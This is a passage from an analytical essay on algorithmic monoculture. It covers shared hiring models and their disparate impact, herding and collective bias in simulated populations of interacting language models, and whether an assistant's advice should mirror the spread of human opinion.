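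Because the models always give the same score to the same gameplay, Bommasani and colleagues could also calculate how every applicant would have done at every position. Every applicant would have had a recommendation from at least one model. But applicants would have needed to send 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

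The overall averages also hid larger disparities in some positions. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. American regulators usually look for discrimination when the ratio is below 0.80. About a quarter of the applications from Black candidates went to positions where the ratio was below 0.80 and the difference was statistically significant.

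Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think critics exaggerate the harm of employers sharing an algorithm. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one either way. In their example, two firms each hire one of three candidates. If both use the same ranking, there are six possible rankings, and candidate C misses out in two. If each firm has its own, there are 36 combinations, and C misses out in 12. C's chance of missing out is one third in both cases. They also doubt that getting past the screening stage is worth much to someone who never gets a job. And discrimination may be easier to find in one algorithm than in the interactions of many.

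They do accept that several different algorithms can hold more information than one, and can give unfamiliar kinds of candidate a better chance. An employer could get the same information by combining the algorithms into one, though it is unclear whether that is practical.

The equal odds in their example depend on knowing nothing about the rankings. In the kidney example, we know that the shared system always puts type B second. There are still 1,000 patients without a kidney, but all of them are type B. Hedden and Raghavan allow for cases like this. If every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, sharing one will certainly shut a group out, while using several might not. If none is that biased, several algorithms could still shut out a group by bad luck when a single one could not. So the effect of a monoculture on a group depends on which group the shared system favors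 and how consistently.

The pymetrics models were not language models, but *Monocultural Biases* (2026) argues that if employers switched to language models with correlated biases, they would create new patterns of exclusion instead of continuing the old ones. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) used randomised trials to show that writing with a model makes people's texts more alike and can influence the opinions they express.

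### Populations of interacting models

In the examples so far, no decision affected another. When copies of a model respond to each other, the population can become deterministic even if the individual copies are not. The evidence for this comes from simulations.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) had agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents each chose one of two words, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered its recent rounds. To simulate large groups, the researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, then drew choices from those probabilities. They checked that this gave results close to those from running the models directly.

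GPT-4o started with no preference between "White" and "African". In small groups, 62.6% of the runs that reached agreement settled on "African", and this share rose to 72.0%, then 98.1%, then 100% as the groups grew. Interaction can also reverse a preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A researcher could not have predicted these results from the first answers of a single copy.

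*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compares such dynamics with data from people by adapting the 2006 Music Lab study for 13 models. In the original study, participants chose among 48 unfamiliar songs in parallel online markets, some of which showed how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. In the adaptation, each simulated listener picked four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some markets showed how many recommendations each song already had, and some of those also listed the most popular songs first.

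Seeing the counts moved the models' recommendations away from those of listeners who had seen none. Measured by KL divergence, the average shift was about nine times the human shift when the songs were in random order, and four times when they were ordered by popularity. More capable models herded less. With the popular songs first, GPT-5's shift was close to the human one, while Gemma 3 4B's was more than eight times as large.

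Human markets also tended to correct themselves. In 15 of the 16, later choices were closer than earlier ones to what people preferred without seeing the counts. The models corrected themselves much less consistently.

The comparison with people is rough because the 2006 participants heard the songs, chose how many to try, and downloaded them rather than recommending them. Hashemi and colleagues call for a matched human experiment. Each of their markets also contained copies of only one model.

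Herding differs from majority-following in that the winner may not be the option most of the models would have picked alone. Each song's share was stable from one group to another when the models couldn't see each other's choices, but when they could, parallel markets with the same model and the same songs produced different winners. A concentrated result from interacting models may therefore reflect a few early choices.

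*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) found extreme agreement on the first day of a simulated freight market, but whether it lasted depended on how prices, capacity and ratings responded. The paper also cites experiments in which language models kept making similar choices even when the payoffs rewarded being different, while people varied their choices. We don't know whether models in real markets behave this way, and we can't learn it from the hiring data because the pymetrics models did not respond to each other.

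### Diagnostic or target

Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models mostly give the same advice on dilemmas that divide people. They worry that a model which advises millions of users and always takes the same side pushes all of them in one direction. They describe the human distribution as a "diagnostic tool rather than a prescribed target", and don't argue that an assistant should draw its advice at random from what people would say. They leave open what it should do when people really disagree.

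Suppose a million users are split 60/40 between two ways of handling a dilemma, and one in ten people advised against their own view changes their mind. An assistant that always recommends the majority's option would persuade 40,000 people, making the split 64/36. After ten such rounds, it would be 86/14. An assistant that recommends each option as often as users favor it would persuade 24,000 people in each direction, so the split would stay at 60/40.

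This is the best argument for treating the distribution as a target, and it doesn't depend on the advice suiting anyone. Slocum and colleagues make a related case with an example in which 55% of people would reduce income inequality by raising the minimum wage, while 20%, 15% and 10% favour three other policies. Ideally, they would like a model to reflect that range, because one that gives the first answer 99% of the time may reinforce the dominant view as more people get their information from it. Taubenfeld and colleagues also advocate the fair representation of diverse populations "through distributional alignment" in their ethics statement, which is hard to reconcile with calling the distribution only a diagnostic.

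But random advice preserves diversity only across users. Someone who asks the income question once sees only one policy, with a 10% chance that it is the least popular one. On a 60/40 dilemma, someone who asked twice would get contradictory advice 48% of the time. Two people in identical circumstances could get opposite advice for no reason that either could discover or challenge. Taubenfeld and colleagues note that users value consistency.

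For advice, a reply that lists the options and how many people favour each would avoid most of this. Every user can get the same reply and see the disagreement without all being pushed one way, although the size of the majority might sway some. The reply also uses the human distribution as information instead of drawing an answer from it. This doesn't work for decisions about scarce goods, because after describing the disagreement over who should get a kidney, someone must still choose a recipient.

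The models in Taubenfeld and colleagues' study had to pick one action, so the results apply to users who insist on a single answer. How much assistants narrow people's choices in practice depends partly on how many users insist on one.
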